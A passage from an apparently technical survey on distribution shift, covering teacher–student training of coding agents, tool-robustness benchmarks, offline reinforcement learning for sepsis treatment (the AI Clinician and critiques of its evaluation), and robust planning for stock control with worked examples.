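Runs that passed every test could still be harmful to learn from. Some tasks were so easy that an agent solved them despite getting stuck in a loop, and a long series of nearly identical actions has a large effect on the weights. Lauffer and colleagues therefore removed any run with the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. This removed only 3.6% of the runs for the 32B student, but when those runs were left in, it scored 36.4% instead of 40.0%. For the 7B student, 8.5% of the runs were removed, and leaving them in lowered its score on SWE-bench Lite, another set of such tasks,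 from 17% to 11%. It had scored 13.3% before training.

The filter may also remove examples of recovery that a student needs if it tends to get stuck in loops. If applied to whole runs, it would discard the yamllint example, in which the student read files more than 20 times in a row before the expert broke the loop.

### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original DAgger, including its option of letting the teacher take some of the actions early in training. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability β, which declines over training, and the student acts otherwise. The teacher labels every turn, regardless of who acted.

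They compared this with three common methods. Supervised fine-tuning here means behaviour cloning on the teacher's successful runs. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, the student makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces those that score above their average. If a weak student fails every attempt, the scores are all equal and it learns nothing from that task.

In on-policy distillation, the student acts alone and the teacher grades every token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. The signal for a token is

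log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token).

If the student assigned a probability of 0.5 to opening a certain file and the teacher assigns 0.05, the signal is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, and training makes that choice less likely. Scoring each choice this way provides much more feedback than one test result per run, and it covers the states the student visits. It requires the teacher's token probabilities, which are not available for most commercial models. A weak student's early runs also soon go wrong, so many of the turns the teacher grades come from runs that are already failing.

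The teacher was a coding model with 30 billion parameters, and the students had 4 and 8 billion. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes. This is similar to the corrections of Lauffer and colleagues, except that the teacher labels every turn.

| Training method | Who acts during data collection | Solved, 4B | Solved, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
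| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | student | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | student | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| One handover | student, then teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-level mixing | both, at random | **27.3%** | **29.8%** |

These scores cover 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 did not run in the test setup. Much of the improvement over the untrained model came from learning to finish. The 4B model submitted a repair in 52% of runs before training and in 98% after supervised fine-tuning. Turn-level mixing scored higher than on-policy distillation by 3.9 points (about 18 tasks) for the 4B student and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) for the 8B student. Two equally good agents could differ by that much on 466 tasks by chance, although the ranking was the same for both students, which is some reassurance.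 The comparison with reinforcement learning is less fair, because GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods drew on a pool of 2,338.

A second measurement supports the covariate-shift explanation. Li and colleagues let the 4B student work on 100 tasks and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the states it reached. During supervised fine-tuning, this divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, as if the student were still improving on the teacher's states while getting worse on its own. With turn-level mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. This divergence is more relevant to DAgger than the distance between histories, because two histories can look very different and still require the same next action.

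### How long the teacher should help

The best amount of help seems to vary with the task and with how the researchers filter the data. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) compares teacher continuations of different lengths. On HotpotQA, where agents search Wikipedia to answer questions, the benefit levelled off after two or three teacher turns. On ALFWorld, a household game played through text, five turns worked better than one and almost as well as letting the teacher finish, with 22% fewer teacher tokens than letting it finish. After several turns, the teacher's choices have usually led to states that the student is less likely to reach by itself.

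Brief guidance can be enough to rescue a failing run because many failures start with one bad turn. He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PivotOPD*, traced failed runs to an early decisive mistake and found that guiding the model for a few turns afterwards often restored success. On-policy distillation eliminated most unfinished runs, but the decisive mistakes persisted. One explanation, from *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), is that once a wrong tool call has returned a useless result, grading the tokens that follow cannot recover the run that a correct call would have produced.

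In *MobileLLM-R2*, on-policy distillation reached 19.00% accuracy on a test of multi-turn tool calls. Having the teacher write only the next turn in each state raised this to 24.88%, while letting the teacher finish the run and keeping only verified runs gave 16.50%. This seems to conflict with the results of Lauffer and colleagues, who found that the latter method improved performance. The results may differ because of how many runs passed verification. Only 37.2% passed in *MobileLLM-R2*, so the filter removed many of the hardest recoveries. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, 62.3% passed when Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished the main set of tasks for the 32B student.

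Another approach adjusts the teacher's help to the student's performance. In *DTDD* (2026), the teacher takes over during training only when its predictions diverge enough from the student's. On ALFWorld, the takeover rate started at 90% and fell to almost zero, rising again briefly when training became unstable. The best success rate was 81.3%, compared with 76.5% for on-policy distillation, though this result comes from a single training run.

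### Small students and leading models

The students in these experiments were small research models, and their scores are far below those of leading systems. On SWE-bench Verified, R&D World (2026) lists 95.5% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, both from June 2026. The benchmark is of little use at that level. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed. The audit found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of those tasks. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. These problems matter less for the comparisons above, because each method started from the same student and was scored on the same tests.

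Newer tests are harder. On Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses ten tasks from companies' private code, the best system, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models in the title and four others on tasks drawn from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and found that none met the standard expected of an employee.

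For the strongest models there may be no better teacher to copy. In *LLM4Cov*, Zhang and colleagues partly replaced the teacher's judgement with a measurement of how much of a chip design the testbench exercises. They sampled several of the student's drafts, picked the worst and kept a repair only if it raised this coverage by enough. The teacher wrote the first repairs, and the student could supply its own later. The resulting 4B model had a pass rate of 69.2%, 5.3 points above its teacher. The method needs an automatic score that reliably identifies the better of two attempts, which many tasks lack.

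### Tools that mislead or fail

Tools can also change for reasons unrelated to the agent's behaviour. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) altered 199 short tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, each based on a documented bug or a published study. They grouped the alterations by the part of the interaction they affected and tested 21 models, nearly all with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

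Researchers also adapted domain randomisation from robotics. They used reinforcement learning to train a 3B model on about 4,000 tool-calling examples, each with one of 16 alterations to the wording, the available tools or the tool labels. The training included no runtime errors. The table compares this model's loss of accuracy, in percentage points relative to unaltered tasks, with that of a 3B model trained on clean examples.

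| What changed | Example | Typical loss, all models | 3B, clean training | 3B, randomised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | a typo in the user's request | under 5 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Available tools | a second tool with the same name but the wrong parameters | 10–20 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Tool labels | a wrong tool with "Fast" in its name | about 40 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool responses | the first call times out | about 30 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

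Randomised training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered tasks, which was about 64% for both 3B models. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Tool errors lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 37.7 points and Qwen3-8B's by 29.3.

Zhou and colleagues call misleading labels a "reward" perturbation because the labels advertise a tool's cost or speed. The correct tool stays the same, so in the terms used earlier this is an observation shift. Training only on changed wording and extra tools still raised accuracy on tasks with misleading labels from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training on a set of the same size that included misleading labels raised it to 30.3%.

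The model unexpectedly improved on runtime errors, which it had not trained on. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to greater persistence. Across 1,194 tests in which the first call failed, the model with clean training failed 808 times, including 380 in which it gave up without making another call. After randomised training, it failed 702 times, including about 240 in which it gave up. Failures from wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the model tried again more often but was not always right. The test may overstate the value of persistence because it gives full credit for a correct repeat call after any error, including a refusal of access, where the same call would usually fail again in practice.

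Tools that share a name were the exception, since the loss did not shrink even though the training included them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that telling such tools apart depends on the model's capacity. In one model family the loss did disappear at 32B parameters, but two other 32B models still lost 10 and 12 points, so size alone does not seem to be enough.

All these tests ended after one chance to recover. In a repair lasting dozens of turns, the same persistence could get an agent past a temporary failure or keep it in a loop like the one in the yamllint run.

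## Treatment policies learned from hospital records

A hospital can't let an unfinished policy try out drug doses on patients, so it can't use DAgger's loop. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe an alternative in which the learner gets a fixed record of past decisions and does not interact with the environment during training. Unlike behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the people in the records, so the policy has to depart from what they did. Each departure is a self-induced shift, and the learner cannot observe its effects before deployment.

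### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that damages the organs and often lowers blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but how much of each they give varies widely. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presents a dosing policy learned from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital.

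Komorowski and colleagues divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into 4-hour steps with 48 variables, such as heart rate and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 states. Each of the two drugs had five dose levels, zero and the four quartiles of the doses doctors gave, which makes 25 possible actions. The only reward came at the end, and was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, and computed the policy with the highest expected reward in the resulting model.

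The policy recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more frequent use of vasopressors. In a second database, with 79,073 admissions to 128 intensive care units, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have raised this to 30%. The policy's estimated value in this database was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

If a share m of patients dies, the average reward is 100 − 200m, so a value of 84.5 implies a death rate of about 8%. Komorowski and colleagues also discounted rewards by 1% per step, which makes the implied rate even lower. The actual hospital death rate in this database was 16.4%. Halving it by changing doses would be extraordinary, since Komorowski and colleagues themselves say that the new sepsis treatments of the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce mortality.

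### Scoring a policy that nobody has used

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of one policy from records that another policy produced. Komorowski and colleagues used importance weighting, with one weight for each patient's whole stay:

w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctors(aₜ | sₜ)

A hospital stay gets more weight if the new policy would have made the same choices as the doctors. If the policy always picks the same dose in a given state, one disagreement reduces the weight to zero. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, then over 13 steps they would agree with the policy every time in only one stay out of 8,192.

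Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured this problem for a similar policy learned from the same Boston database. Three of them also worked on the AI Clinician. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero, and their stays lasted 3.7 steps, compared with the usual 13. Even for a policy that always made the doctors' most common choice, only 167 patients had a weight above zero. One estimator ranked never treating anyone above every other policy, because it counted only patients who had needed no drugs.

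Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by scoring a softened policy, which takes the recommended action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. Every patient's stay then gets some weight, but stays in which doctors departed from the recommendation get very little. If doctors are equally likely to choose the recommended dose or the one given instead, a stay with one disagreement gets about 1/2,400 of the weight of a stay with none.

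Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out the same anomaly in the published results. In most of the 500 models built for the AI Clinician, giving no patient any drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They argued that a policy can score well by choosing different treatments from the doctors in the hardest cases, because patients who die despite good care then barely affect its score.

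Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug policy scores well because the weights keep only the healthiest patients. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so they argue that the same bias cannot explain its score. Their reply explains the no-drug policy's high score, but it does not show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's choices were typical. A method that ranks withholding all drugs above ordinary care provides weak evidence for any policy that often disagrees with doctors.

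Komorowski and colleagues' second argument was that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match the doses that survivors received.

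Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues rightly replied that this version used a much smaller set of patients and a different model, so its recommendations are weak evidence about the original. Jeter and colleagues' criticism of the 4-hour steps does not depend on the rerun. Blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one step, and the training data then show a patient with normal pressure who received the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that 4-hour steps are coarse and called them a compromise with the available data.

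### Why rarely used treatments look best

Suppose that 80% of patients survive on each of 25 doses, and that the records contain ten patients per dose. The chance that all ten survive on a given dose is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and the chance that this happens for at least one of the 25 doses is 94%. A learner that picks the dose with the best record will therefore usually choose one on which all ten patients survived, and will overestimate its survival rate by 20 percentage points.

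A dose given to only a few patients is the most likely to have a perfect survival record by chance. If the true survival rate is 80%, the chance that all patients survive is 41% with four patients and practically zero with 400. Overrating a dose also raises the estimates for every state that leads to it, because the value of a state includes the value of the best action available later. A learner that could experiment would try the dose and correct its estimate, but this is impossible when learning only from hospital records.

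Gottesman and colleagues saw a related effect in the sickest patients, for whom their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment. Almost all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. With hardly any records of what happened without treatment, the algorithm rated this rarely tried option as potentially better.

The AI Clinician had some protection against this because Komorowski and colleagues excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. In the other 237 states the share was 5% or less, which is at most about 12 records, since the training set held roughly 240 per state.

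As further evidence for their model, they simulated the doctors' policy in it and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. This tests the model mainly on common treatments, for which data are plentiful.

Coverage describes how well the records include what the new policy will do. One measure is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between how often the new policy reaches a state and takes an action there, and how often that pair occurs in the data:

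C = max over (s, a) of d_new(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

If a state and dose account for 10% of the new policy's decisions but 0.1% of the records, C is at least 100, and 100,000 records contain only 100 examples of that pair. If the pair never occurs in the records, C is infinite. Unlike the weights for whole stays, C does not multiply from step to step, so it can be moderate even when almost no patient's treatment matches the new policy throughout. To benefit from this, the learner has to combine information from different patients, which requires a good description of the patient's state.

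### Pessimism

Pessimism means choosing the action with the best cautious estimate instead of the best average. Suppose one action has a mean reward of 0.9 over 4 cases and another has 0.7 over 400. With a penalty of 1/√n, where n is the number of cases, the scores are

0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65.

The first action has the higher mean, but the second has the higher penalised score. If the first action's mean stayed at 0.9, its penalised score would overtake the second's at 17 cases.

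For a single decision, this rule guarantees that the loss from choosing wrongly is at most twice the penalty on the best action, provided every penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate. Under that condition, the chosen action's true value is at least its penalised score, which is at least the penalised score of the best action. The best action's penalised score is in turn below its true value by at most twice its penalty. If the best action is the one with 400 cases, the loss is at most 0.1, however little data there is on the others.

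The AI Clinician constrains actions in a simple way, by excluding treatments with fewer than five observations and having the planner choose the best of the rest. A cutoff like this excludes the action with 4 cases but would use a mean of 0.9 over 5 cases without adjusting for the small sample.

Conservative Q-learning lowers values instead. A Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. While fitting these values to the records, the method adds a penalty:

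α · [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions]

Minimising the first term lowers the highest estimates, and the second term raises the estimates for actions that doctors took. If an action accounts for half of the sum in the first term but only 5% of the records, its estimate falls on balance. The method needs no counts, so it also works with neural networks and states that never repeat exactly. The constant α sets how cautious the method is.

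Another cautious method is to plan for the worst plausible transition model, as in the stock-control case. All of these methods keep the policy close to what doctors already do. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) accept that limit in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* and argue that records are more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

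### Hidden reasons for a doctor's choice

Pessimism protects against errors caused by too few records, but more records do not help if doctors acted on information that the records lack. Suppose some patients in the same recorded state look more ill than others, and doctors can see this difference but the records do not include it. Suppose also that the high dose raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups.

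| How the patient looks | Share of patients | Given the high dose | Survival on low dose | Survival on high dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 50% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| Less ill | 50% | 10% | 85% | 95% |

Nine in ten patients on the high dose looked very ill, so survival on that dose is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95% = 63.5%. On the low dose it is 81.5%. The learner therefore estimates that the high dose lowers survival by 18 percentage points, when it actually raises survival by 10. With a million records, the penalty for uncertainty would almost vanish, but the estimate would be the same.

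Importance weighting fails for the same reason. Half of all patients in this state received the high dose, so each patient who received it gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimated survival if everyone received it is again 63.5%. The correct weights are 1/0.9 for those who looked very ill and 1/0.1 for the rest, which give the true figure of 77.5%, but the learner cannot compute them without knowing how the patients looked. When the policy gives everyone the high dose, the relation between the recorded state, the dose and survival also changes, so this is not pure covariate shift.

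No statistical test can establish that the records contain every such reason, as Gottesman and colleagues stress, so researchers have to rely on clinicians' knowledge. The dispute over the AI Clinician is an example. In the case that Jeter and colleagues highlighted, doctors had tolerated very low blood pressure for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that external factors most probably explained this. If so, the AI Clinician was trained on decisions whose reasons were missing from its data.

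They had tried to remove one known hidden reason by excluding patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn as futile. They identified these as patients who had received vasopressors, were taken off them by the end of the recorded period, and died within 24 hours. Patients who came off vasopressors and survived stayed in the data, so the rule may make stopping the drugs look safer than it was.

### When the model is also wrong

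Even with every relevant variable recorded, 750 clusters can only approximate a patient's condition. Gottesman and colleagues reran a simpler 100-cluster version from different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that poor coverage can multiply this kind of error. They assume that some model in the class is within ε of the truth for every input, and that no input is more than C times as common in use as in training. Ordinary least squares, which picks the model with the smallest average squared error in training, can then have a squared error of almost Cε² in use, even with unlimited data.

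Suppose ε = 0.1 and C = 25. Model A is wrong by 0.1 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.01 under any conditions. Model B is exactly right on 96% of the training inputs and wrong by just under 0.5 on the other 4%, so its average squared error in training is just under 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and least squares picks B. If only inputs from the 4% occur in use, B's squared error is almost 0.25, nearly 25 times A's.

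Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, compares each candidate model f with every rival g, but only on inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold τ:

minimise over f the maximum over g of the average of 1{|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ τ} · [(f(x) − y)² − (g(x) − y)²]

With τ = 3ε = 0.3, the method compares A and B only on the 4%, where B is clearly worse, so it picks A. B's perfect record elsewhere no longer offsets its large errors. Unlike importance weighting, the method requires no information about the conditions of use.

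With unlimited data, the guaranteed squared error is at most 17ε², whatever C is. This improves on the worst case for least squares only when C is above 17. With limited data, the bound has a second term that grows with C, so poor coverage still slows learning. Amortila and colleagues also used the method inside an existing offline reinforcement learning algorithm and proved that it avoids the multiplication there if coverage is measured by density ratios. Earlier results imply that no algorithm can avoid it under a weaker measure of coverage. The procedure does not appear computationally practical in its current form, and it assumes pure covariate shift, which does not hold when treatment decisions had hidden reasons.

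### From records to the bedside

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues checked the AI Clinician's recommendations for four obvious hazards they had defined, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points and the AI Clinician at 20,079. Retraining the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each such choice reduced its count to 18,929.

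This check does not depend on estimated survival, but it covers only states that patients reached under their doctors' care, and the policy's doses could lead to other states. The study's value estimates, 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the doctors, are harder to believe. On the original scale, they would mean that almost everyone survives under the policy and half of all patients die under the doctors, but 81% of patients in the original Boston data were alive after 90 days.

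Using the AI Clinician at the bedside would also change its inputs. The Boston records list laboratory results under the time the sample was taken, so the system could use some values before doctors would have received them. At the bedside, it would have to wait for the results. The records also date from 2001 to 2012, and Gottesman and colleagues warn that a policy may stop working when treatment standards change, even in the same hospital.

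Researchers at Imperial College London planned prospective tests in Britain. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a study in two hospital trusts in "shadow mode", in which the doctors on duty do not see the recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a follow-up with bedside computers in four intensive care units and a total of 64 patients and doctors. It was meant to test feasibility before a randomised trial. Its registry entry, dated February 2023, gives the study's status as unknown. Neither study appears to have published results, and no trial has yet shown that the policy improves survival. Most other AI models for intensive care also remain at the development or validation stage, according to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*.

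Other experiments have examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios with suggestions from the AI Clinician, and *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* used six simulated patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared how often physicians chose the treatment experts rated best with how often they would have chosen it by always following the advice. Doctors' responses also matter for off-policy evaluation, because at the bedside a doctor would see the recommendation and could reject it. The AI Clinician's published score does not estimate the value of the resulting policy.

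## Stock control planned against the worst plausible demand

A shopkeeper usually knows what an order will do, because the goods arrive and sell at known prices, and is uncertain mainly about demand. Next season's demand may differ from last season's in ways that no record shows, so the shopkeeper can plan for the worst demand distribution in an uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach to stock control back to work by Scarf in 1957.

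### A single order

A shop buys units for 4 each and sells them for 10, and unsold units are worthless at the end of the day. According to the shop's records, the number of customers is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The shop's profit depends on the order as follows.

| Order | No customers (10%) | One customer (30%) | Two customers (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | −4 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
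| Two units | −8 | 2 | 12 | **7** |

Suppose an adversary can move a share d of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. With two units on the shelf, the best outcome earns 12 and the worst loses 8, so the average profit falls from 7 to 7 − 20d. With one unit, the gap between the best and worst outcomes is only 10, so the average falls from 5 to 5 − 10d. Both orders earn an average of 3 at d = 0.2. Above that, one unit is the better order in the worst case, and above d = 0.5 it is best to order nothing.

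The adversary can change the probability of each level of demand, but it can't choose the demand on a given day. If it could, it would always choose a day with no customers, and the only safe choice would be to order nothing. Planning for the worst-case average is therefore less conservative than planning for the worst possible day.

At d = 0.3, the probability of an empty shop quadruples to 40%, and the probability of two customers halves to 30%. Ordering two units then earns 1 a day on average, while ordering one earns 2. If the nominal distribution is right, the cautious order of one unit earns 5 a day instead of 7. The cautious order therefore gains 1 in the bad case and loses 2 in the expected one, so if these were the only two possibilities, it would be better on average only if the bad case had a probability of more than two thirds. Worst-case planning does not use such probabilities,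 so it makes most sense when nobody can estimate them or when the shop could not survive the bad case.

### Planning over several days

Most shops can keep unsold goods, so today's order affects tomorrow's stock. A robust Markov decision process (robust MDP) has the same states, actions and rewards as an ordinary one, but replaces the single nominal model with an uncertainty set of transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues credit the basic theory to two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Its central result is the robust Bellman equation, which computes the best worst-case value V of each state by working backwards from the last step:

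Vₜ(s) = maxₐ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · [r(s, a, s′) + Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here U(s, a) is the set of transition distributions that the adversary may use after action a in state s. An ordinary Bellman equation has the same form without the minimum.

Suppose the shop trades for two days, has room for two units, and can keep unsold units overnight. The adversary may move d = 0.3 of the probability on each day. On the last day, one unit in stock brings in at least 6 on average, and two bring in at least 9. Each unit costs 4, so a shop with an empty shelf should order one unit, for a worst-case profit of 2. A shop that already has one unit should not buy another, because the second would add only 3 to its worst-case revenue. The worst-case values of starting the last day with 0, 1 or 2 units are therefore 2, 6 and 9.

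The value of the first day's order includes the value of whatever is left over.

| Order on day one | No customers | One customer | Two customers | Nominal average | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 2 | 8 | 8 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| Two units | 1 | 8 | 14 | 10.9 | **7.0** |

The robust policy orders two units on the first day and becomes cautious only on the last. Leftover units still have value on the first day, so the gap between the best and worst outcomes of a two-unit order is 13 instead of 20, and the adversary can do less damage.

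The policy that is best under nominal demand fills the shelf to two units on both days. Its expected profit is 16.0 if the records are right and at least 6.4 in the worst case. The robust policy's expected profit is 14.2 if the records are right and at least 7.0 in the worst case. It therefore gives up 1.8 in expected profit under nominal demand to raise the guaranteed minimum by 0.6.

For problems without a last day, robust value iteration applies the same equation repeatedly, with a discount factor γ below 1 on future rewards. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, as in ordinary value iteration.

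### Why the adversary chooses state by state

The robust Bellman equation solves a small separate problem for each state and action. This gives the right answer if the adversary's options at one state, or one state-action pair, do not depend on what it does at another, a condition called rectangularity. Under (s, a)-rectangularity, the adversary chooses separately for every state and action. Under s-rectangularity, it makes one choice for each state, without knowing which action the policy will pick.

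The difference matters if the policy can act at random. Suppose the shop has room for either umbrellas or sun hats. Umbrellas earn 6 in rain and 2 in sunshine, and hats earn the reverse. If the adversary can choose the weather separately for each product, it chooses sunshine for umbrellas and rain for hats, so each product earns 2, and so does a coin flip between them. If the adversary must choose the same weather for both products, the coin flip earns 4 on average. When the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, randomising never helps, and at least one optimal policy is deterministic.

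Real uncertainty often links different days or states. For example, the shopkeeper may know that demand can collapse on at most one of the two days. Filling the shelf to two units every day would then guarantee 10.0 instead of 6.4. But the adversary's options on the second day would depend on what it did on the first, so the shopkeeper could no longer work out the second day's worst case separately.

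With two days, it is easy to check every case, but larger problems can be hard. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that, without s-rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in a reasonable time. This holds even with finitely many states and an uncertainty set described by linear inequalities. The paper also cites a result that any robust MDP in which the Bellman equation gives the correct value of every policy can be rewritten as an s-rectangular one.

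Planners therefore often enlarge a linked set until it is rectangular. The guarantee still holds, because the larger set contains the original one, but planners then also prepare for combinations of bad luck they know are impossible. In the two-day shop, this lowers the guarantee for a full shelf from 10.0 to 6.4.

### Measuring how far demand can move

The share d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Other distances give the adversary different options. With the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, it may choose any distribution p that satisfies

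KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ) ≤ δ,

where q is the nominal distribution and δ is the radius of the set. With thousands of possible next states, a direct search over all such distributions would be slow. Duality turns it into a search over a single number.

Let vᵢ be the value of outcome i, and take any λ > 0. For every p in the set, KL(p, q) − δ is zero or negative, so

Σ pᵢvᵢ ≥ Σ pᵢvᵢ + λ · [KL(p, q) − δ].

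Setting the derivative of the right-hand side to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, shows that it is smallest when

pᵢ = qᵢ · exp(−vᵢ/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ qᵢ · exp(−vᵢ/λ).

Substituting this p gives −λ · log Z − λδ, which is a lower bound on the worst case for every λ. Because the adversary's problem is convex, the best such bound is exact:

worst average = max over λ > 0 of [−λ · log Σ qᵢ · exp(−vᵢ/λ) − λδ].

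In the formula for p, the adversary multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse, then rescales the results to sum to 1. For a two-unit order and a radius of about 0.137, the best λ is about 14.4, so the factor doubles each time profit falls by 10. The probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 before rescaling, and 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375 after it. The average profit falls from 7 to 3.25.

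For total variation, the search is over a cap α on the values:

worst average = maxα {average of min(v, α) − d · (α − lowest v)}.

For a two-unit order and d up to 0.6, the best cap is the highest profit, 12, and the formula again gives 7 − 20d. For larger d, the adversary has no two-customer days left to change and starts changing one-customer days, so the best cap drops to 2.

The chi-square divergence is the sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ. Its dual form, for a radius σ, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of the capped values:

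worst average = maxα {average of min(v, α) − √(σ · variance of min(v, α))}.

A Wasserstein set accounts for how far probability moves. Moving a probability of 0.1 from two customers to none uses 0.2 of the radius, while moving it to one customer uses only 0.1. The table compares the four sets in the one-day shop, for radii up to the point where two units stop being the best order.

| Set | Worst average, two units | Worst average, one unit | Radius at which two units stop being best | Demand levels absent from the records |
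|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 7 − 20d | 5 − 10d | 0.20 | allowed |
| KL | found by search over λ | found by search over λ | about 0.155 | excluded |
| Chi-square | 7 − 6.7√σ | 5 − 3√σ | about 0.29 | excluded |
| Wasserstein | 7 − 10w | 5 − 10w up to w = 0.3, then 3.5 − 5w | 0.70 | allowed |

The radii are on different scales, so 0.29 on one is not a larger change than 0.20 on another. The shape of the set can also change which order is best. With the first three sets, a cautious shopkeeper moves from two units to one. With the Wasserstein set, one unit is never strictly the best order. Two units are better than one until w = 0.7, where both orders earn nothing, and beyond that it is best to buy no stock. The change in demand that hurts a one-unit shop most per unit of distance is turning one-customer days into days with no customers. This costs the shop 10 per unit of distance,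 the same as it costs a shop with two units.

The last column matters most when records are short. If the shop's records contain no day without customers, every distribution in a KL or chi-square set gives such a day zero probability, however large the radius, while a total variation or Wasserstein set includes distributions that give it positive probability.

### How much data robustness needs

So far the shopkeeper has known the nominal distribution exactly, but a learner has to estimate it from data. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether learning a robust policy takes more data than learning an ordinary one. They assumed a simulator of the nominal environment that can draw a next state for any state and action.

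With S states, A actions, an effective horizon T = 1/(1 − γ) and a permitted error ε in the value, ordinary learning needs on the order of SA · T³/ε² samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For total variation sets of radius d, Shi and colleagues proved that the requirement is

SA · T² · min(T, 1/d) / ε².

This is never more than ordinary learning needs. With T = 100 and d = 0.1, it is a tenth as much.

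The saving in samples arises because the adversary can send the system to the worst state with probability d at every step, so a good starting state loses its advantage after about 1/d steps. Lu and colleagues proved that, over T steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case values of any two states differ by at most (1 − (1 − d)ᵀ)/d. For 100 steps and d = 0.1, this limit is just under 10, compared with 100 in an ordinary problem. Values with a smaller range take fewer samples to estimate.

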